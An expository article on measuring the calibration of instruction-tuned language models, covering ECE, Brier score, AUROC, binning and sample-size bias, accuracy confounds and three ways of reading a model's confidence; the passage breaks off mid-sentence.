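# Calibration of Instruction-Tuned Language Models under Different Prompting Methods

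## What calibration means for a model that answers questions

A large language model answers a question by generating text, and the answer may be right or wrong. Researchers can also get from the model a number between 0 and 1 to take as the probability that the answer is correct. They call this number the model's confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies, for every value $p$ that its confidence takes,

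$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Of the answers with confidence 0.8, then, 80% are correct.

Calibration is an older idea than language models, and it is usually explained with rain forecasts. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 days is calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of them, and the same must hold for every other probability the forecaster gives. The US National Weather Service began including such probabilities in its public forecasts in 1965, and *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that American forecasters could produce them reliably. Some local television stations did worse, often announcing a 100% chance of rain when it rained only 70% of the time.

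Suppose a language model gives 200 of its answers a confidence of 80%. If 160 of them are correct, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 130 are correct (65%), it is overconfident, and if 190 are correct (95%), it is underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 commercial and open models for their confidence on several sets of questions. Their confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points overall.

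A small gap between the two averages would not have shown that the models were calibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred OpenAI's GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed a decision to a human. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

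### What a calibration result describes

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. A calibrated model gets one in five of its answers at 80% confidence wrong, so one such error is not evidence of miscalibration. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which questions are in the set. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) formally define calibration relative to a distribution of questions, and they name the test set each time. The choice of questions matters a lot in practice. Most of the models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on science trivia and on reading comprehension from the SAT, the US college entrance test, but models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school entrance test.

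Calibration depends on the prompt and on how confidence is measured, as well as on the questions. Confidence can be taken from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, from a figure the model writes when asked, or from the agreement among repeated answers, and these measures may differ. The prompt can change both the answer and the measured confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest other factors that may also matter, including the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the prompt, the confidence measure and the set of questions.

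### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model on a huge body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "The capital of France is", it will probably continue with "Paris". Given only a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

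Instruction tuning turns a base model into one that responds to requests. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for one family of models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and two shorter stages of the same general kind, their models go through:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses;
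- preference optimisation, in which the training data pair a better response with a worse one and the model learns to make the better one more probable;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more frequent.

The scoring procedure can be a second model trained on human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics, a check against a known correct answer. Developers do not all use the same stages, which is one reason to be careful with general claims about "instruction tuning".

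A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple way to make one. The developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded a base model for correct final answers and for putting set markers around its reasoning. During training, its responses grew much longer, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither reward depended on confidence, so a lucky guess earned as much as a well-founded answer. Ettinger and colleagues used the same base model to make two versions of Olmo 3, an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons first.

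Users of a chat model rarely see the exact text it receives. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* stresses that the model still only continues a sequence of tokens, which includes these markers. Formats can differ even between models built on the same base, and using the wrong one can make a model perform much worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message.

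An experimenter can also leave out the chat template and give an instruction-tuned model the same plain text that a base model receives. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* to separate the effect of the training from that of the chat format. They tested the base version of each model, the tuned version without the template and the tuned version with it.

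### The basic forms of prompt

Four forms of prompt recur in research on calibration. With the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" (the answer is Jupiter), they look like this:

- Zero-shot, with no solved examples: "Which planet has the shortest day?"
- Few-shot, with solved examples first: "Which planet is the hottest? Venus. Which planet is nearest the Sun? Mercury. Which planet has the shortest day?"
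- Chain-of-thought, with a request for reasoning: "Which planet has the shortest day? Let's think step by step."
- A request for a confidence: "Which planet has the shortest day? Give your answer, then a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it is correct."

The few-shot prompt above is called "two-shot" because it has two examples. Chain-of-thought prompts can also be few-shot, with examples that include the reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning by default, so studies of chain-of-thought prompting and studies of reasoning models test different things.

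Experiments often combine prompting methods. On most of their question sets, Michael and colleagues used a single prompt that gave the model one example and asked for step-by-step reasoning and a probability for each answer option. They measured nine points of overconfidence with this combined prompt, but the design does not show how much each part contributed.

### Accuracy, ranking and label bias

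Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and a model can be calibrated at any accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to distrust. Changing the prompt can also affect accuracy and calibration differently. When Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, added more solved examples to the prompt, accuracy generally rose while calibration error changed erratically. On one task, deciding when to call an outside tool, the error grew although accuracy held steady.

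What the always-0.7 model lacks is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Three invented models, each with 70 correct answers out of 100, show how the properties come apart:

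| Model | Confidence | Correct answers | Calibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on all 100 | 70 of 100 | yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 on 70, 0.98 on 30 | 70 of 70, 0 of 30 | no | 1.00 |
| C | 0.9 on 60, 0.4 on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | yes | 0.79 |

Model B's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but every answer it scores at 0.98 is wrong. Most users would probably want Model C. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish calibration from ranking, which is the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors. But flagging errors requires ranking. A model with 90% accuracy that reports 0.9 on every answer is also calibrated, and it flags nothing. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence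 before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside its calibration measures.

The word "calibrate" also has an older use in research on prompts, which causes confusion. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI, a few examples and asked it to label film reviews as positive or negative. They found that the model favoured certain labels regardless of the review. When they replaced the review with "N/A" in one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although it should have given each label 50%.

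Their remedy divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then picks the label with the largest result. If a review scores 58% positive and 42% negative, the division gives 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for negative, so the predicted label changes to negative. This "contextual calibration" raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It aims to correct the choice of label, not to ensure that answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that their goal differs from calibration in the statistical sense, and Dhar and colleagues class such methods as aimed at accuracy. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses "contextual calibration" for the correction of label bias.

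Even in its statistical sense, "calibration" can refer to a procedure or a result. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes "calibration methods", which adjust confidence scores, from the "calibration level", how well the scores match correctness. "Calibrating" a model means applying a method, and the resulting level may be good or bad.

### Acting on confidence

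Calibration matters because people and software use confidence to decide what to do with an answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the simplest case. A program can act on a model's answer or hand the decision to a human. Handing over costs $c_\ell$ in human time, and acting on a wrong answer costs a larger amount $c_w$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$, so the program should act only when

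$$p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

When an error costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%. If the model's confidence is ten points too high, an answer reported at 77% confidence is correct only 67% of the time. The program still acts on it, at an expected cost of 0.33 × 4 = 1.32 handovers, when handing over would have cost one. Underconfidence also wastes money, by causing unnecessary handovers.

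An operator can choose a threshold without calibrated confidence by testing several on a sample of checked answers and keeping the one that leaves an acceptable share of errors. This method needs only the ranking of answers by confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that accuracy on the selected answers stays the same under any rescaling of confidence that preserves the order. Calibration becomes necessary when the threshold is calculated from costs, as in the formula above, or when someone reads the confidence as a probability.

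Deferring is also different from abstaining. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a model built for automated decisions, distinguishes them by who makes the decision. The caller decides whether to defer after the model has answered, using any threshold the caller chooses, whereas a model abstains by selecting "I don't know" as one of its options, which it learned to do in training. An application can use both.

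People who chat with a model usually see no confidence score, so they judge an answer's reliability by its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the opening words of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate. Well-calibrated internal probabilities are therefore of little use to readers unless the text conveys them.

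Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. For most current models, anyone who wants a calibration figure has to choose a measure of error and then measure it themselves.

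## How calibration error is computed and what it can hide

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each one. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

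Each gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in its bin. The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, so answers that can be partly right need a different version.

Suppose Model D answers 100 questions. It assigns 95% confidence to 80 of its answers, of which 72 are correct, and 65% confidence to the other 20, of which 9 are correct.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Gap × share |
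|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 90–100% | 80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, would show both bins below the diagonal, because Model D is overconfident in each.

Model E gets the same 81 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 81%. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0, which is better than Model D's. But someone with time to recheck 20 answers would find more errors with Model D, whose 20 low-confidence answers contain 11 of its 19 errors. With Model E, that person would have to pick 20 answers at random and would find about four errors.

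### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For Model D the sum has four parts:

$$\frac{72(0.05)^2 + 8(0.95)^2 + 9(0.35)^2 + 11(0.65)^2}{100} = 0.1315.$$

The eight wrong answers at 95% confidence account for more than half of the total. Model E scores 0.154, so the Brier score reverses the ranking by ECE.

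Lying does not pay under the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Model D also scores higher on AUROC, the measure of ranking from the previous section. There are 81 × 19 = 1,539 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. For Model D, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 792 pairs and the two tie in 675. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (792 + 337.5)/1,539, or about 0.73. Every pair is a tie for Model E, so its AUROC is 0.5.

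The Brier score combines what ECE and AUROC measure separately. With $a$ for overall accuracy, it splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

The equation is exact when all the answers in a bin share one confidence. The first term is calibration error computed with squared gaps. The second term, called resolution, is subtracted from the score and grows as the bins differ more in accuracy. The third depends only on the share of answers that are right. Model D scores 0.0100 − 0.0324 + 0.1539 = 0.1315, and Model E scores 0 − 0 + 0.1539 = 0.1539. Model D has the better (lower) score, despite its miscalibration, because its resolution term is about three times as large as its calibration term.

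Its miscalibration is also easy to repair. Changing its 95% confidence to 90% and its 65% confidence to 45% would bring its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.1215. Relabelling Model E's constant 81% confidence cannot improve its scores.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, built a real version of Model E. They took an image classifier with 85% accuracy and replaced all its confidences with one number, its accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, lowered ECE only to 0.026. The Brier score, computed over all the image classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275 with the constant confidence but improved slightly with temperature scaling. They point out that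 many influential papers on calibration report only accuracy and ECE or a similar measure. Those two measures together cannot detect that a model's confidence is constant.

Less extreme versions occur unintentionally. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, applied temperature scaling to systems that find answers in Wikipedia passages. One system's ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.027. In another test, the confidences after scaling all lay between 10% and 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together. The researchers proposed MacroCE to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It averages the shortfall from 100% confidence over correct answers, averages the confidence over wrong answers, and takes the mean of the two. For the system whose ECE fell to 0.027, MacroCE barely changed, going from 0.442 to 0.444.

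MacroCE doesn't measure calibration, although it has the attractive property that any constant confidence scores 0.5, whatever the accuracy. A model minimises it by giving 100% confidence to every answer with a better than average chance of being right and 0% to the rest. If average accuracy is 70%, a model that truthfully reports 80% confidence in an answer scores worse than one that claims certainty. Brier score and AUROC together measure the same things without this defect.

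### Choosing the bins

Most researchers use equal-width bins, typically 10 or 15 of them. Language models tend to report high confidence, so most answers land in the top one or two bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 99% confidence, with 45 correct, and another 50 at 91%, all correct. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. If the two groups were in separate bins, each would have a gap of 0.09 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE would be 0.09.

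Equal-count bins avoid some of this. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of the same size, so confidence ranges with more answers get more bins. The choice of binning method made little difference to the results of Si and colleagues. Equal-count bins are awkward when models write their confidence as a round number. If 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of exactly 95%, bins of ten must split them arbitrarily, and the result may depend on the order of the answers in the file. Using one bin for each distinct value is simpler in that case.

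Some papers report other summaries of the same gaps. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.20 for Model D. It is fragile because, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, the largest gap usually comes from a bin with only one or a few answers. A single correct answer at 35% confidence, alone in its bin, would raise the maximum error to at least 0.65 but add only 0.0065 to the ECE of 100 answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap. It is 0.10 for Model D, against an ECE of 0.08, so figures from papers that use different summaries are not directly comparable.

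Binning can also make ECE jump when confidence barely changes. For example, a model that answers half of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer 50% confidence has an ECE of 0. If its confidence rises to 50.1% on the right answers and falls to 49.9% on the wrong ones, and a bin boundary lies at 50%, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE rises to 0.499.

SmoothECE removes the boundaries. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, smooth the data with a bell-shaped curve, or kernel, before they compute the error. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, $z_i$ for its outcome (1 or 0) and $K(t, c_i)$ for a kernel centred on $c_i$. Then

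$$\text{SmoothECE} = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i K(t, c_i)\,(z_i - c_i)\right| dt.$$

SmoothECE uses a kernel to spread each answer's error over nearby confidences, where it adds to or cancels the errors of neighbouring answers. In the example with 50.1% and 49.9%, the errors overlap almost completely and SmoothECE stays close to 0. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the kernel reflects at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range, and a fixed procedure picks its width, so the user has nothing to tune. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless set the width themselves, to 0.05, in their tests of language models. A wide kernel can hide opposite errors, as a wide bin can.

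In practice, the jumps seem harmless for large test sets with finely graded confidences. For the image classifier of Chidambaram and Ge, ECE and SmoothECE were 0.0942 and 0.0944 before any correction, and 0.0259 and 0.0260 after temperature scaling. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) likewise found that binned ECE closely tracks a smoothed version on image classifiers. The jumps are a bigger problem for confidences that a language model writes out, because round figures such as 80% and 90% fall exactly on the usual bin boundaries. Whether a 90% answer is binned with the 85% answers or the 95% ones then depends on the software's convention for boundary values.

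### Small test sets

ECE is too high on average when it is computed from few questions. In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated model will not get exactly 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence right. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, these chance deviations add to the error whether the model gets too many or too few answers right.

The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, 20 each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence, the expected chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the five bins are 0.088, 0.084, 0.076, 0.062 and 0.036. Their average, 0.069, is the model's expected ECE even though its true error is zero, and individual test runs vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.026. With 1,000 questions the expected ECE drops to about 0.022, and with 10,000 to 0.007. Small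 test sets are common in this field. GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions, for which the same calculation gives an expected ECE of about 0.05.

Comparing two prompts does not cancel this bias, because the bias is largest where calibration is best. If every bin has a true gap of 0.10, chance rarely reverses the sign of a gap, and the expected ECE on 100 questions is about 0.12. A prompt that removed the error completely would, on average, appear to lower ECE from 0.12 to 0.07, an improvement of 0.05 when the true improvement is 0.10.

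In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of real image classifiers, used them to simulate results with a known calibration error, and compared each estimator's output with that known value. Equal-count bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins. With fewer than 500 answers, the methods they tested could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10 percentage points, and detecting 2 points required more than 10,000 answers. These figures are for the root-mean-square form of the error, so they apply only roughly to ordinary ECE.

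Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each bin, so chance gaps between confidence and accuracy grow. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins rises with sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias that give an optimal number of bins. One corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the bias. Another, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed, keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

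The Brier score is a plain average over answers, so it doesn't have this bias, but its calibration term does, for the same reason as ECE.

### When a prompt changes accuracy

A prompt that makes a model more accurate can lower its ECE without changing its confidence. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.25 if 70% of its answers are correct, and 0.10 if 85% are. The lower ECE is not evidence that the model's confidence has become a better guide to which answers are correct. The table compares a plain prompt with three invented alternatives that each reduce ECE from 0.25 to 0.10.

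| Prompt | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% on all | 70% | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.50 |
| Raises accuracy | 95% on all | 85% | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.50 |
| Lowers confidence | 80% on all | 70% | 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.50 |
| Sorts the answers | 95% on half, 65% on half | 70% (90% and 50%) | 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.74 |

Only the last prompt helps a user find errors, but the Brier score does not rank it first either. The score's third term, $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, falls from 0.21 to 0.13 when accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, so a more accurate prompt can get a lower (better) score without helping users find errors. Subtracting that term leaves 0.063 for the plain prompt, 0.010 for each of the two middle prompts and −0.028 for the last prompt, which then ranks first.

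When higher accuracy lowers ECE, users do benefit in one sense, because someone who takes a stated confidence of 95% at face value is less misled when the model is right 85% of the time than when it is right 70% of the time. But ECE can fall this way without the prompt improving the model's confidence, and the benefit may not last on harder questions. Higher accuracy can also raise ECE. A model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, and a prompt that raises its accuracy to 85% while its stated confidence stays at 70% makes it underconfident by 15 points.

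Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that the problem does not require a constant confidence. Suppose that a model's correct answers have an average confidence of $\mu_1$ and its wrong ones $\mu_0$, and that these stay fixed while accuracy $a$ changes. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then

$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

With $\mu_1 = 0.95$ and $\mu_0 = 0.85$, raising accuracy from 70% to 85% lowers ECE from 0.22 to 0.085.

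Mei and colleagues found this pattern in four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked each model for answers and confidence on five sets of questions, averaged its accuracy and ECE over four prompts, then correlated the two across the five sets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and nearly as strong for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. It was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four overall. A model with a fixed confidence above its accuracy on every set would produce a correlation of −1, because its ECE would equal that confidence minus its accuracy. The models did often give more than 85% confidence even to wrong answers.

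However, the correlation is based on only five points, and one of them is far from the rest. All the models scored below 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers chose partly because GPT-4 had failed them, and above 90% on two of the other sets. Such an outlier can produce a strong correlation largely by itself. The result shows that these models did not lower their confidence nearly enough on the hardest set, but it is weaker evidence about small differences in accuracy, such as those between prompts.

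Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one was larger, or thought for longer, than the other. Across 40 comparisons, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. They then repeated the calibration comparisons with accuracy under control, in three ways:

- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- They reweighted the more accurate model's answers, so that right ones counted for less and wrong ones for more, until its accuracy matched the other's.
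- They had both models rate the same pool of answers.

In the example of the constant 95% confidence, reweighting lowers accuracy from 85% to 70% by giving each right answer a weight of 0.82 and each wrong one a weight of 2. ECE returns to 0.25, and the apparent improvement disappears. In the real data, the model with the lower raw ECE stayed ahead under all three methods in only 28% of 120 cases. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than ten points.

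Raw ECE was not necessarily misleading in the other 72%, because reweighting can itself create miscalibration. A model that always gives 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to 70% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.15. A less accurate model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time would then appear better calibrated, although both were perfectly calibrated on the actual questions. Keeping only questions with shared outcomes has a similar weakness, because it also selects answers by whether they were right. Both methods isolate how much confidence a model gives to its right answers and to its wrong ones. This helps explain why ECE changed, but it cannot replace ECE as a description of how far to trust the model's confidences.

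### Which probabilities and answers count

On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can measure calibration on the chosen answer alone or on every option. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a reason to include the other options. Two image classifiers may give "no creature" the same top probability but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal", and that difference matters for a self-driving car.

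Scoring only the chosen answers and scoring every option can give very different ECEs. Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-option questions and, when asked about each option separately, states 95% for all four. Scoring the chosen answers gives an ECE of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Scoring every option gives 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, because only one option in four is correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options. Their highest figures for stated percentages include an ECE of 0.713 and a Brier score of 0.695, for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with its chat template. A model that stated 96.3% for every option would have almost the same results, with an ECE of 0.713 and a Brier score of 0.696. Gemma was apparently giving almost the same high percentage to right and wrong options, which is a serious failure, but a different one from being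 71 points too confident in the answers it would choose.

Token probabilities behave differently because they add up to 1 across the four options. If a model with 70% accuracy puts 95% on its choice and divides the remaining 5% equally, the ECE of its chosen answers is again 0.25. Over all options the ECE is 0.125, because the chosen options are too high by 25 points on average and the three others are each too low by about 8. Scoring every option therefore nearly triples the error for stated confidence in the earlier example and halves it for token probabilities. When a study scores all options, the difference between its stated and token-probability figures is not due entirely to the way the model expresses confidence.

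Even the probability of the chosen letter has two common definitions. One is the raw probability of the letter as the next token. The other divides that by the total probability of all the valid letters, which discards any probability the model assigned to spaces or to words such as "The". Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both for five small models with five prompts on five sets of questions. The two definitions gave ECEs that differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, one model's ECE was 0.891 by the first and 0.066 by the second. Part of the difference arose because their code used different rules to choose the letter whose probability it took and the letter it graded, but 0.114 remained after they used one rule for both.

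The same study shows how scoring errors can distort a comparison of prompts. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Their program looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models had put it inside a sentence. A better search of the same responses found that 76% were correct. If a model assigned 90% confidence to every answer, this scoring error would raise its ECE from 0.14 to 0.76, and a reader would probably blame the reasoning prompt.

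### Comparing two prompts

A fair comparison runs both prompts on the same questions, with the same model, confidence measure and marking rule. It should report:

- the number of questions, and a confidence interval for the difference between the prompts, which researchers can obtain by resampling the questions many times while keeping each question's two results together;
- accuracy and average confidence for each prompt, so that readers can see which of them moved and in which direction;
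- ECE with the number and type of bins, and a reliability diagram that shows how many answers each bin holds;
- the Brier score, preferably with its three terms;
- AUROC, with the number of wrong answers behind it, since 100 questions at 95% accuracy leave only five;
- whether the scores cover the chosen answers or all options, and how the researchers normalised any token probabilities;
- the share of responses from which they could read a confidence, and what they did with the rest.

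The share of responses that yield a usable confidence can determine the result. With one wording of the question, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of the responses that Mistral-7B, an open model, gave on a set of film reviews. An ECE for that prompt would be computed from a single answer out of 500. If two prompts fail on different questions, researchers should also compare them on the questions where both produced a usable confidence.

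If accuracy differs by more than a few points, the comparison needs a check that holds accuracy fixed. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the reweighted ECE by default and corroborating it with the questions that have shared outcomes. The raw ECE should be reported alongside both because of how reweighting affects a calibrated model.

Few studies report all of this. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) comes fairly close, reporting intervals for accuracy and ECE, along with Brier scores and AUROC, for two models in two languages. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but the paper warns against treating the low remaining error as a sign of usefulness.

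## Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, the confidence figure it writes, or the agreement among its repeated answers. The example below uses invented figures to show all three measures for the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, but Sydney is a common mistake.

### Token probability

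The answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, so it takes only one token. Suppose the options are Sydney (A), Canberra (B), Melbourne (C) and Perth (D), and the model gives the letters probabilities of 0.25, 0.60, 0.08 and 0.03. It answers B with a confidence of 0.60, or 0.60/0.96 = 0.625 if we rescale the four probabilities to add up to 1.

A free-text answer usually has several tokens. If answer $y$ has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its probability after prompt $x$ is the product of theirs. Long answers have small products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe as length normalisation:

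$$p(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}.$$

If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98, the product is 0.49 and the length-normalised score is 0.70.

This score makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it is not the probability that the answer is right. If the model writes "Canberra, Australia" and each of the two extra tokens has a probability of 0.99, the score rises to 0.83, although the answer is no more likely to be correct. The plain product is the probability of only one exact wording. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability is split among these wordings.

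P(True) avoids both problems by asking a second question with a one-token answer. The researcher shows the model the original question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of "true" as the model's confidence (for example, 0.80 for Canberra). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use P(True) in their comparison of base and tuned models and credit it to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues.

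### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its written answer. Asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, a model might write "Canberra" and "0.95". It can also use a phrase such as "likely", which the researcher converts to a number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats percentages and hedged phrases as separate signals and maps each hedge to a distribution instead of a single value.

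A written figure hides how probable the other figures were. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a mixed measure that recovers this. After the text "0.", it takes the probability $P(d)$ of each digit $d$, rescaled so that the ten digits add up to 1, and computes

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If the digit 9 has a probability of 0.7, 8 has 0.2 and 5 has 0.1, the confidence is 0.89. A model that writes 0.9 after every answer may still have different digit probabilities each time, so this measure can rank answers with the same stated confidence. Unlike stated confidence, it requires access to token probabilities.

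### Sample agreement

To measure sample agreement, a researcher asks the same question several times, at a sampling temperature that lets the responses vary, and finds the share that give the most common answer. Suppose that of ten responses, four are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra", one is "The capital is Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". Agreement on exact wording is 0.4. Seven responses name Canberra, so grouping by meaning gives a confidence of 0.7.

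Nakkiran and colleagues call the grouped version semantic confidence. If $B$ is the rule that assigns each possible response $z$ to a group, then

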